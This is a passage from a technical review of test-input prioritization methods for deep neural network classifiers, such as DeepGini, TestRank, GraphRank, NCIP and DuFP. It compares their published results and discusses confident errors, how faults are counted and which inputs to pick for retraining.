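| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 70.1% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 49.6% | 56.4% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 88.7% | 82.5% |
| SVHN, corrupted | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 50.3% | 58.6% |

PRIMA averaged 68.4% and DeepGini averaged 68.2%. PRIMA did better on all three adversarial pools but worse on the ordinary and corrupted images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A tester who expects mostly ordinary inputs would have little reason to run the mutants.

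### Learning from neighbouring examples

TestRank uses inputs for which the tester already knows whether the network was right. If the network misclassified several similar images, it may well misclassify the new one too. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TestRank*, rank inputs as follows:

1. Record the network's raw scores for each input, before softmax.
2. Train a separate network, without labels, to turn images into lists of features, so that similar images have similar features.
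3. Connect each image to its 100 most similar images, which creates a graph.
4. Train a graph neural network, which combines information from connected points, to predict which of the labelled images the classifier gets wrong.
5. Train another small network to combine the result with the raw scores, then rank the unlabelled images by their predicted chance of failing.

Comparing every pair of images would be slow, so TestRank skips comparisons between two unlabelled images. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 8,000 labelled images and about 31,000 unlabelled ones, so this shortcut removed about 63% of the comparisons. The shortcut lowered the results by only 0.95% on average.

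Li, Li and colleagues measured the share of selected inputs that fail, averaged over labelling budgets no larger than the total number of failures. Unlike APFD, this measure ignores the later part of the ranking. On three CIFAR-10 networks, TestRank's results were 9%, 20% and 14% higher than DeepGini's. The two larger gains were on networks whose training data had unequal numbers of images per class. On one of these networks, many failures came from two classes, a pattern that labelled examples can reveal.

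The comparison also included dropout and distance-based surprise, but excluded least confidence, margin and entropy. This omission probably matters little, because those three scores were so similar to DeepGini in the replication.

More importantly, TestRank learned from 8,000 labelled images, which DeepGini didn't use. Labelling that many random images for a network with 70% accuracy would itself reveal about 2,400 failures. TestRank makes sense for a team that already has these labels, but a fairer test would also give them to a simpler method. For example, a tester could estimate the error rate for each predicted class and combine it with the least-confidence score.

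### Testing graph neural networks

Some classifiers work on inputs that are linked to one another. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node, each citation is a link, and the classifier predicts each paper's research field. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphRank, a method for ranking test inputs for these classifiers.

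GraphRank describes each node by its softmax vector, entropy, Gini score and dropout uncertainty. The description also includes the node's number of links, averages over its neighbours, and the output of a separate classifier that uses only the node's own features. A set of decision trees, trained on labelled nodes, then predicts which others will fail. GraphRank splits the labelling budget across ten rounds and retrains the trees on the new labels after each round.

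Yang, Wang and colleagues tested it on three large graphs with four networks each, using the same kind of measure as TestRank. They included DeepGini, entropy and margin, but not least confidence. The table shows averages calculated from their published results for the 12 combinations.

| Ranking | Average share of labelled nodes that fail |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 59.9% |
| DeepGini | 61.8% |
| Margin | 62.4% |
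| GraphRank without repeated retraining | 63.7% |
| GraphRank | 69.1% |

GraphRank had the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations, but without repeated retraining it led margin by only 1.3 percentage points. Most of its advantage therefore comes from retraining as labels arrive, which the simple scores could not do.

The simple softmax scores also differed more here than in the replication. For one network on a graph of Reddit posts with 41 classes, entropy reached 47.5%, DeepGini 52.2% and margin 56.5%. The choice of softmax score may therefore matter when there are many classes and the tester labels only the top-ranked inputs.

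On the largest graph, GraphRank's extra training and predictions took 27 minutes, compared with seven minutes for dropout and almost none for DeepGini. NodeRank, a rival method that mutates the network, took 97 minutes with only six mutants. GraphRank led NodeRank by about three percentage points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Testing a retrained model

When developers retrain a model, the new version may get inputs wrong that the old one got right. Srinivasan and Raphael call these regression faults and designed RiskBlend to find them. In their example, a hospital updates a model that predicts readmission and needs doctors to check its predictions, which takes 10 to 15 minutes per case.

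RiskBlend compares the two versions of the model and combines four signals:

- how close an input is to known regression faults in a labelled validation set;
- how much the predicted probability has changed;
- whether the predicted class has changed, and how close the probability is to the boundary;
- how much the nearby training data has changed.

It tests each signal on the validation set and gives more weight to those that rank the faults better.

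The new information can help a lot. Suppose the probability of readmission falls from 0.9 in the old model to 0.1 in the new one. DeepGini uses only the new prediction, which gives a fairly low Gini score of 0.18. RiskBlend also takes into account that the predicted class has changed.

Srinivasan and Raphael used four tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, income, hospital readmission and credit-card defaults. They tested five types of classifier and four kinds of update, with 15 repetitions of each combination. They describe this as 1,200 configurations per dataset, but the numbers multiply to 300 per dataset and 1,200 in total. RiskBlend had a higher average APFD than DeepGini and the other three baselines in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and update. Its average lead over DeepGini was 0.13 to 0.22, depending on the dataset. RiskBlend's ranking took 0.3 to 9 seconds, while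 DeepGini's took less than a millisecond.

All four tasks have two classes, so DeepGini ranks inputs in the same order as least confidence, margin and entropy. The comparison therefore covers the simple confidence scores, but it omits an even more obvious baseline, which is to label only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. A tester could find every regression fault this way, because with two classes the models' answers must differ whenever the old model was right and the new one is wrong.

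The published fault rates allow a rough estimate of how well it would work to start by labelling the inputs on which the two model versions disagree. On average, 3.6% of the bank inputs and 14% of the credit-card inputs were regression faults. If each update corrected about as many inputs as it broke, the versions would disagree on 7.2% of the bank inputs and 28% of the credit-card inputs. Labelling these first, in random order, would give an APFD of about 0.96 for the bank data and 0.86 for the credit-card data, compared with RiskBlend's 0.956 and 0.860.

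The true figures depend on how many inputs each update corrected, but the estimate suggests that most of RiskBlend's advantage could come from checking whether the answer changed. Srinivasan and Raphael's ablation is consistent with this. Removing the signal that includes this check lowered APFD by 0.03 to 0.07, more than removing any other signal did. Removing the change in probability slightly improved the ranking, and removing the change in nearby training data made almost no difference.

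## Confident errors, repeated faults and retraining

DeepGini and the simpler softmax scores all rely on a network being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, which is usually the case. Rescaled APFD measures how often this holds, because it is the chance that a failing input ranks ahead of a correctly classified one. The APFD figures that Li, Chen and colleagues published for DeepGini on ordinary test images rescale to 84% for CIFAR-10 and 86% for Fashion-MNIST. So in about one in six or seven of these pairs, the wrong prediction looked more certain than the correct one.

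### How the assumption fails

Suppose a tester uses least confidence to rank ten inputs for a two-class network, which gets four of them wrong, two with very high scores:

| Position | Top score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.55 | Correct |
| 3 | 0.61 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.68 | Correct |
| 5 | 0.74 | Correct |
| 6 | 0.82 | Correct |
| 7 | 0.88 | Correct |
| 8 | 0.93 | Correct |
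| 9 | 0.97 | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.99 | Wrong |

The two confident errors come last, so after labelling eight inputs the tester has found only two of the four failures. APFD is 1 − 23/40 + 1/20 = 0.475, which rescales to 0.46, slightly worse than a random order. DeepGini, entropy and margin would give the same order because there are only two classes.

Inputs unlike the training data can also produce confident errors, because softmax only compares the classes with one another. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 1.5 to both pixels of a left-lit picture, so that a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 become 2.4 and 1.6. The two-pixel classifier's hidden outputs are then 0.8, 0 and 3.0, and it predicts "both" with a score of 0.998. No training picture could have raised the third neuron's output above 1, but the softmax vector does not show that this picture did.

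The assumption also fails when a network classifies an input correctly but with a low top score. Labelling that input uses up budget without finding a failure. This is common even when the ranking works well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, used DeepGini to select 50, 100, 150 and 200 MNIST images for LeNet-5. Averaged over these four sizes, the network had classified about 74 of the 125 selected images correctly. DeepGini still found about 51 failing images on average, while random selection found only one.

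*DeepGD* (2023), which presents a selection method with several objectives, points out that uncertainty is less reliable when the network is poorly trained. Yang, Wang and colleagues give a small example from a graph network in which only one of the three nodes with the highest entropy is a failure.

### What calibration can change

In the ten-input example, the average top score is 0.77 but the network is right only 60% of the time, so it is overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 2, the top scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.93 become 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78. These scores are more realistic, but their order is the same, so the tester still finds the confident errors last. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of some inputs, but it can't add information about them.

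Calibrating each predicted class separately could help more. If a network is right only 60% of the time when it answers "cat" with a score of 0.97, but 90% of the time when it answers "dog" with a score of 0.80, the "cat" predictions should be checked first despite their higher scores. Measuring these accuracies requires labelled examples of both.

Even a perfectly calibrated network makes confident errors. Of 10,000 inputs with a top score of 0.99, it gets about 100 wrong, and least confidence can't identify them because it ranks all 10,000 equally. Finding them requires information from outside the softmax vector.

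### Deliberately misleading inputs and ordinary shifts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built test pools to exploit these weaknesses. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects inputs, to generate some inputs that a network classified correctly but with high uncertainty and others that it misclassified with high confidence. They then mixed each group into the original test data and tried eight selection methods, including DeepGini, least confidence, dropout, distance-based surprise, TestRank and PRIMA.

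Each method was scored by the number of failures it found as a share of the most it could have found with the same budget. This share fell by an average of 52% when the pool contained uncertain but correctly classified inputs, and by 40% when it contained confident errors. The largest drop was 87%. Methods that use more than the softmax vector were also affected.

These figures show that someone can defeat the methods, but not how often it happens in practice. The size of the drop depends on how many misleading inputs the pool contains. If somebody adds 1,000 correctly classified inputs with nearly even softmax vectors, a tester who can label 500 inputs and picks them by uncertainty ranking may find no failures.

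More ordinary changes in the data do much less damage. Zhang and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on several shifted versions of MNIST. In the corrupted, adversarial and EMNIST pools, half the images came from the shifted data (EMNIST is a separate collection of handwriting). For the label shift, they changed how common each digit was, so that about a third of the images were zeros. The table shows the average number of failing images among the 125 selected.

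| Pool | Random | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 51.3 |
| Label shift | 1.8 | 46.8 |
| Half EMNIST | 9.5 | 69.0 |
| Half corrupted | 14.3 | 76.8 |
| Half adversarial | 61.3 | 118.3 |

DeepGini was far better than random selection on every pool. Its relative advantage shrank as failures became more common, partly because no method can find more than 125 failures in 125 images.

Distance-based surprise did even better than DeepGini in this study. Averaged over 22 classification settings, 105 of the 125 inputs it selected were failures, compared with 59 for DeepGini. Zhang and colleagues recommend distance-based surprise for finding failures. This contradicts the replication by Weiss and Tonella, in which surprise ranked inputs worse than DeepGini did.

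Some of the surprise results look too good. In one pool of Android apps, the network misclassified fewer than 4% of the apps overall but every app selected by surprise score. The program may have compared each input with training data from its true class instead of its predicted class, which would leak the labels. Confirming this would require inspecting the code, but the recommendation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

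### Instability across training checkpoints

A network that makes a confident error may not have been confident in it throughout training. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called NCIP, which compares a network's predictions at different checkpoints, or copies of the network saved during training.

The method takes its inspiration from neural collapse, a pattern that appears in many classifiers late in training, when they already make almost no mistakes on the training data but the loss is still falling. It concerns the features, meaning the outputs that the final layer receives, and has four parts:

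- The features of training inputs from the same class gather tightly around their average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes simply the class with the nearest average.

NCIP measures how far a checkpoint is from collapse by the standard deviation of the cosines of the angles between its weight vectors. With three classes in a plane, full collapse would put the vectors at 120° to one another. Each cosine would be −0.5, so the standard deviation would be 0. If the angles were 90°, 120° and 150°, the cosines would be 0, −0.5 and −0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

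The ranking then works as follows:

1. Take the last 90% of the saved checkpoints and calculate the standard deviation of the cosines for each.
2. Select the final checkpoint, then repeatedly add the one whose value differs most from those already selected, until there are 30.
3. Run every test input through all 30 and measure how much the softmax vector varies.
4. Combine this variation with the margin of the final network, and rank the inputs.

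For step 3, let S be the selected checkpoints, pₘ(c) the score that checkpoint m gives class c, and p_final(c) the final network's score. The measure is the average total variation distance:

TVD(x) = (1 / 2|S|) · Σₘ Σ_c |pₘ(c) − p_final(c)|

The final score standardises both parts by subtracting the pool's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

NCIP(x) = z(TVD(x)) + z(1 − margin(x))

Suppose a two-class network gives two inputs the same final top score of 0.99. At four selected checkpoints, the first input's score for that class was 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.99, while the second's was 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Their TVDs are 0.305 and 0.018, so NCIP ranks the first input well ahead, although DeepGini gives both the same score. But if a network learned a mistake early and its scores then stayed stable, perhaps because many training labels were wrong, TVD would be low and NCIP would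 miss the mistake too.

Liu and colleagues tested NCIP on 14 combinations of dataset and network. They report RAUC, the area under the curve of failures found divided by the area for a perfect order, so a perfect order scores 1. A random order scores a little over 0.5, or more if many inputs fail. The table also gives RAUC for the first 500 inputs. The last row averages the published figures for all 14 combinations.

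| Dataset and network | RAUC, DeepGini | RAUC, least confidence | RAUC, NCIP | First 500, DeepGini | First 500, least confidence | First 500, NCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.541 | 0.545 | 0.563 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.839 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.584 |
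| All 14 pairs | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.909 | 0.647 | 0.649 | 0.701 |

NCIP beat DeepGini on 13 of the 14 pairs, on both measures. The gains were mostly small on images and much larger on film reviews. On adversarial images, NCIP's average RAUC was 0.937 and DeepGini's was 0.895. Over the first 500 of those inputs, however, the two were about level, with DeepGini at 0.964 and NCIP at 0.962.

The ablation shows that it matters which checkpoints the method compares. TVD alone had an average RAUC of 0.885, hardly better than DeepGini. Adding the checkpoint selection raised it to 0.903, and adding the margin as well raised it to 0.909.

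It's less clear that neural collapse explains this. If training lasts 100 epochs, the candidate checkpoints start at epoch 11, long before the final phase. The selection rule also picks checkpoints that differ from one another, so it includes some that are far from collapse. The method may work simply because it samples a varied set of networks, as an ensemble does.

NCIP needs no extra labels, but it needs the saved checkpoints, which a team testing somebody else's model is unlikely to have. It is also slower than softmax scoring. For ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset, selecting the checkpoints took 148 seconds and ranking the inputs took another 374, compared with 19 seconds for the softmax scores.

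### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

Other methods look for the missing information in the training data. DATIS, introduced in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), was a forerunner of DuFP, the method from the previous section that combines ambiguity and atypicality. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, DATIS first ranks inputs by how well nearby training examples support the predicted class over competing classes, then removes redundant inputs from the selection. They argue that it can overlook an input that is far from all the training data but still closest to one class.

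DuFP adds a score for that case. It takes the outputs of the second-to-last layer, scales each list of outputs to length 1, and measures the distance r_c from the test input to its k-th nearest training example in class c. On CIFAR-10, the recommended setting makes k about 7. A short distance means that the class has many examples nearby, so the method estimates the density of class c as:

f(x | c) = η / (V · r_c^d)

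Here η is the share of the class's examples that k represents, d is the number of outputs, and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball with radius 1. Ambiguity is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class. Atypicality is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.

DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores and rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across the pool. This removes η, V and d. If the classes are equally common in the training data, only two distances remain, r_p for the predicted class and r_o for its strongest competitor:

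- ambiguity = ln(r_p / r_o), rescaled
- atypicality = ln(r_p), rescaled

The final score is usually 0.8 times ambiguity plus 0.2 times atypicality. Four inputs show the effect of the second term:

| Input | r_p | r_o | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

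D ranks ahead of C on ambiguity alone, but C is far from every class, so its atypicality moves it up to second place. Because of the rescaling, adding one extreme input to the pool can also change the order of the others.

The table compares the methods on the original test sets. The figures are rescaled from the published APFD using each network's accuracy, so 50% corresponds to a random ordering and 100% to a perfect one. The DATIS column covers only the ranking stage of DATIS.

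| Dataset | DeepGini | Least confidence | DATIS | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 86.4% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 85.9% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.6% | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 91.6% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 87.6% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 88.9% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

DuFP beat DeepGini on every dataset, by 0.5 to 4.9 points. DATIS did worse than DeepGini on five of the six, so using distances to training examples isn't always better than using confidence. On corrupted inputs, DuFP beat DeepGini by 0.6 to 2.4 points of ordinary APFD.

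DuFP can still miss some unusual inputs, because scaling every list of outputs to length 1 discards their size. The picture from the faulty sensor has hidden outputs of 0.8, 0 and 3.0, which scale to 0.26, 0 and 0.97. The hidden outputs of an ordinary picture with both pixels lit (a = 0.8 and b = 0.7) scale to 0.20, 0 and 0.98. The two scaled lists are almost identical, so DuFP would treat the faulty picture as typical. Distance-based surprise keeps the original sizes and would give the faulty picture a score of 3.60 if the training set were the three pictures used earlier to illustrate that measure.

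DuFP took 11 seconds to rank the tests for CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes for DBPedia, which has 560,000 training texts. DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second for each. A tester who has the training data but no checkpoints could use DuFP, and one who has only checkpoints could use NCIP. Neither study tested the other's method, so there is no direct evidence about which ranks tests better.

### Many failures from one fault

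All these results count failing inputs, not faults. In ordinary software testing, APFD counts each fault once, at the first test that reveals it. Counting every failing input instead can give a high score to a test order that repeatedly reveals the same fault.

Suppose ten of the 20 inputs in a pool fail. Eight failures come from fault A, one from fault B and one from fault C. The first order below starts with all eight A failures, while the second starts with one failure from each fault.

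| Order | APFD by failing input | APFD by fault | Faults found in first three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A, ten correct, B, C | 0.65 | 0.36 | 1 |
| A, B, C, ten correct, seven A | 0.40 | 0.93 | 3 |

The first order scores higher on the usual APFD, but the second is much more useful for finding out what is wrong with the network.

Nobody knows in advance which failures share a fault. Liu and colleagues treat each combination of true and predicted class as a fault type, so all the cats that a network labels "dog" count as one. With the first 5% of CIFAR-100 images, NCIP found 374 types on DenseNet-121 and DeepGini found 360. This measure is easy to calculate but crude. In the two-pixel classifier, the single wrong constant causes some dim pictures to be labelled "left" and others "right", which would count as two types.

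Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead grouped failures by their content, an approach that Zhang and colleagues adopted. For images, a pre-trained ResNet-50 turns each misclassified input into a list of features. The UMAP algorithm compresses these lists, and the DBSCAN algorithm then looks for dense groups among them, each of which counts as one fault. DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of its groups, so a failure unlike any other may not count as a fault.

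Zhang and colleagues checked whether the groups were meaningful by retraining networks on 85% of the inputs in one group and testing them on the remaining 15% and on the other groups. On MNIST, accuracy rose by an average of 67% on the same group and 21% on the others. On film reviews, the figures were 79% and 16%. Their conclusion that each group represents a unique fault is too strong, because they checked only three groups per dataset and training on some inputs naturally helps most with similar ones. Still, it is reasonable in practice to define a fault as a set of inputs that retraining fixes together.

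The next table averages their results for three LeNets on the original MNIST images and four classifiers on the original film reviews. Geometric diversity, also from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, selects inputs whose features are as varied as possible, without using the network's outputs. DAT selects uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data, and random ones from the rest.

| Selection | Digits: failures | Digits: groups | Reviews: failures | Reviews: groups |
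|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.1 | 0.9 | 20.4 | 3.4 |
| Geometric diversity | 4.9 | 1.0 | 22.1 | 3.3 |
| DeepGini | 60.8 | 9.7 | 63.6 | 2.7 |
| DAT | 2.8 | 0.4 | 33.1 | 6.9 |

On film reviews, DeepGini found three times as many failures as random selection but slightly fewer groups of failures. APFD does not measure this redundancy. On digits, DeepGini found far more of both, so how much redundancy matters depends on the task.

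Diversity alone was little better than random selection. Across the study's 30 settings, geometric diversity found on average 21.8 failures in 3.95 groups, and random selection found 21.6 in 4.01. A varied selection avoids repetition, but the network classifies most of its inputs correctly. Diversity probably works better for choosing among inputs that already look likely to fail, as in the second stage of DATIS.

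The group counts are not fully reliable. For one set of Android apps, the published table gives random selection an average of 0.25 failures but 4.25 groups, which is impossible. For all 15 methods, the counts are also the same in two different pools of reviews, probably because of a copying error. Neither problem affects the digit and review results above.

### Choosing data for retraining

A tester who has found some failures will often want to retrain the network on them. However, the inputs most likely to fail might not be the best training data, for several reasons.

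The most uncertain images can be near-duplicates, and labelling 100 copies of almost the same picture teaches the network little more than labelling one. They can also be ambiguous. Suppose half of all readers take a smudged digit for a 4 and half for a 9. A network that gives each class a score of 0.5 is already as accurate as it can be, and training it on the label "4" makes it falsely certain. People are also more likely to mislabel ambiguous images, and a wrong label teaches the network a new mistake.

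Zhang and colleagues used the same experiments to compare methods for finding failures and for retraining. They retrained each network on the selected inputs, with or without the original training data, and measured accuracy on the rest of the pool. The table shows the average number of failures among 125 selected inputs, then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Pool | Random | DeepGini | Surprise, distance-based |
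|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.0; +0.96 | 51.3; +0.45 | 59.8; +0.42 |
| Half MNIST, half EMNIST | 9.5; +5.97 | 69.0; +5.34 | 119.8; +5.04 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network (GRU) | 24.5; +4.85 | 59.8; +4.40 | 116.3; +2.65 |
| Android apps, half from 2019 | 5.3; +0.76 | 46.5; +0.32 | 125.0; −27.90 |

In these four pools, the methods that found more failures produced smaller gains. Across the study, random selection gave a larger gain than DeepGini in at least 15 of the 22 classification settings. DeepGini did better in some, including a pool with adversarial reviews, where it gained 8.2 points and random selection gained 7.5.

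The collapse on Android apps probably happened because retraining made the network forget much of what it had been getting right. For this dataset, Zhang and colleagues retrained only on the selected inputs, and surprise had selected only inputs that the network got wrong. The retraining data therefore contained only exceptions to what the network had learned.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods that find failures, because it removes the selected inputs before measuring accuracy. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 132 of the 10,000 MNIST images. After random selection, about 131 of these remain among the other 9,875 images, so accuracy can rise by at most 1.33 points. DeepGini removes 51 of the failures, so accuracy can rise by at most 0.82 points. Random selection achieved 72% of its possible gain and DeepGini 55%, so the two are closer than in the raw figures. Random selection was still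 ahead on the film reviews, where this bias is negligible because thousands of failures remain either way.

Much of the gain may also come from further training on the original data rather than from the selected inputs. On MNIST, random selection added one failing image on average to 60,000 training images, yet retraining removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining mistakes. Most of that reduction probably came from the further training. The results don't include a run that retrained without new inputs, which would show how much.

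In Weiss and Tonella's replication, DeepGini did slightly better than random selection on corrupted inputs. The difference between the two is small in most of these experiments, and which one does better depends on the data.

KMNC had the highest average gain in the 22 classification settings, at 4.37 points, followed by geometric diversity at 4.31. DAT, which was designed for retraining, gained 4.01 points, and DeepGini gained 3.59. These averages depend heavily on one adversarial MNIST pool, where KMNC gained 37.4 points and random selection gained 38.3, so they are weak evidence that coverage is a good way to choose training data.

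Misleading inputs can make retraining harmful. Hu and colleagues retrained 80 networks on selections from pools that contained generated inputs that were uncertain but correctly classified, and 55 became less accurate. The test design made some of this loss almost inevitable, because half of those generated inputs went into the data used to measure accuracy. The original network had already classified them all correctly, so retraining could not improve accuracy on them. But the selected inputs also did little to correct mistakes on other inputs, and in some cases random selection repaired the network better than PRIMA, TestRank or distance-based surprise.
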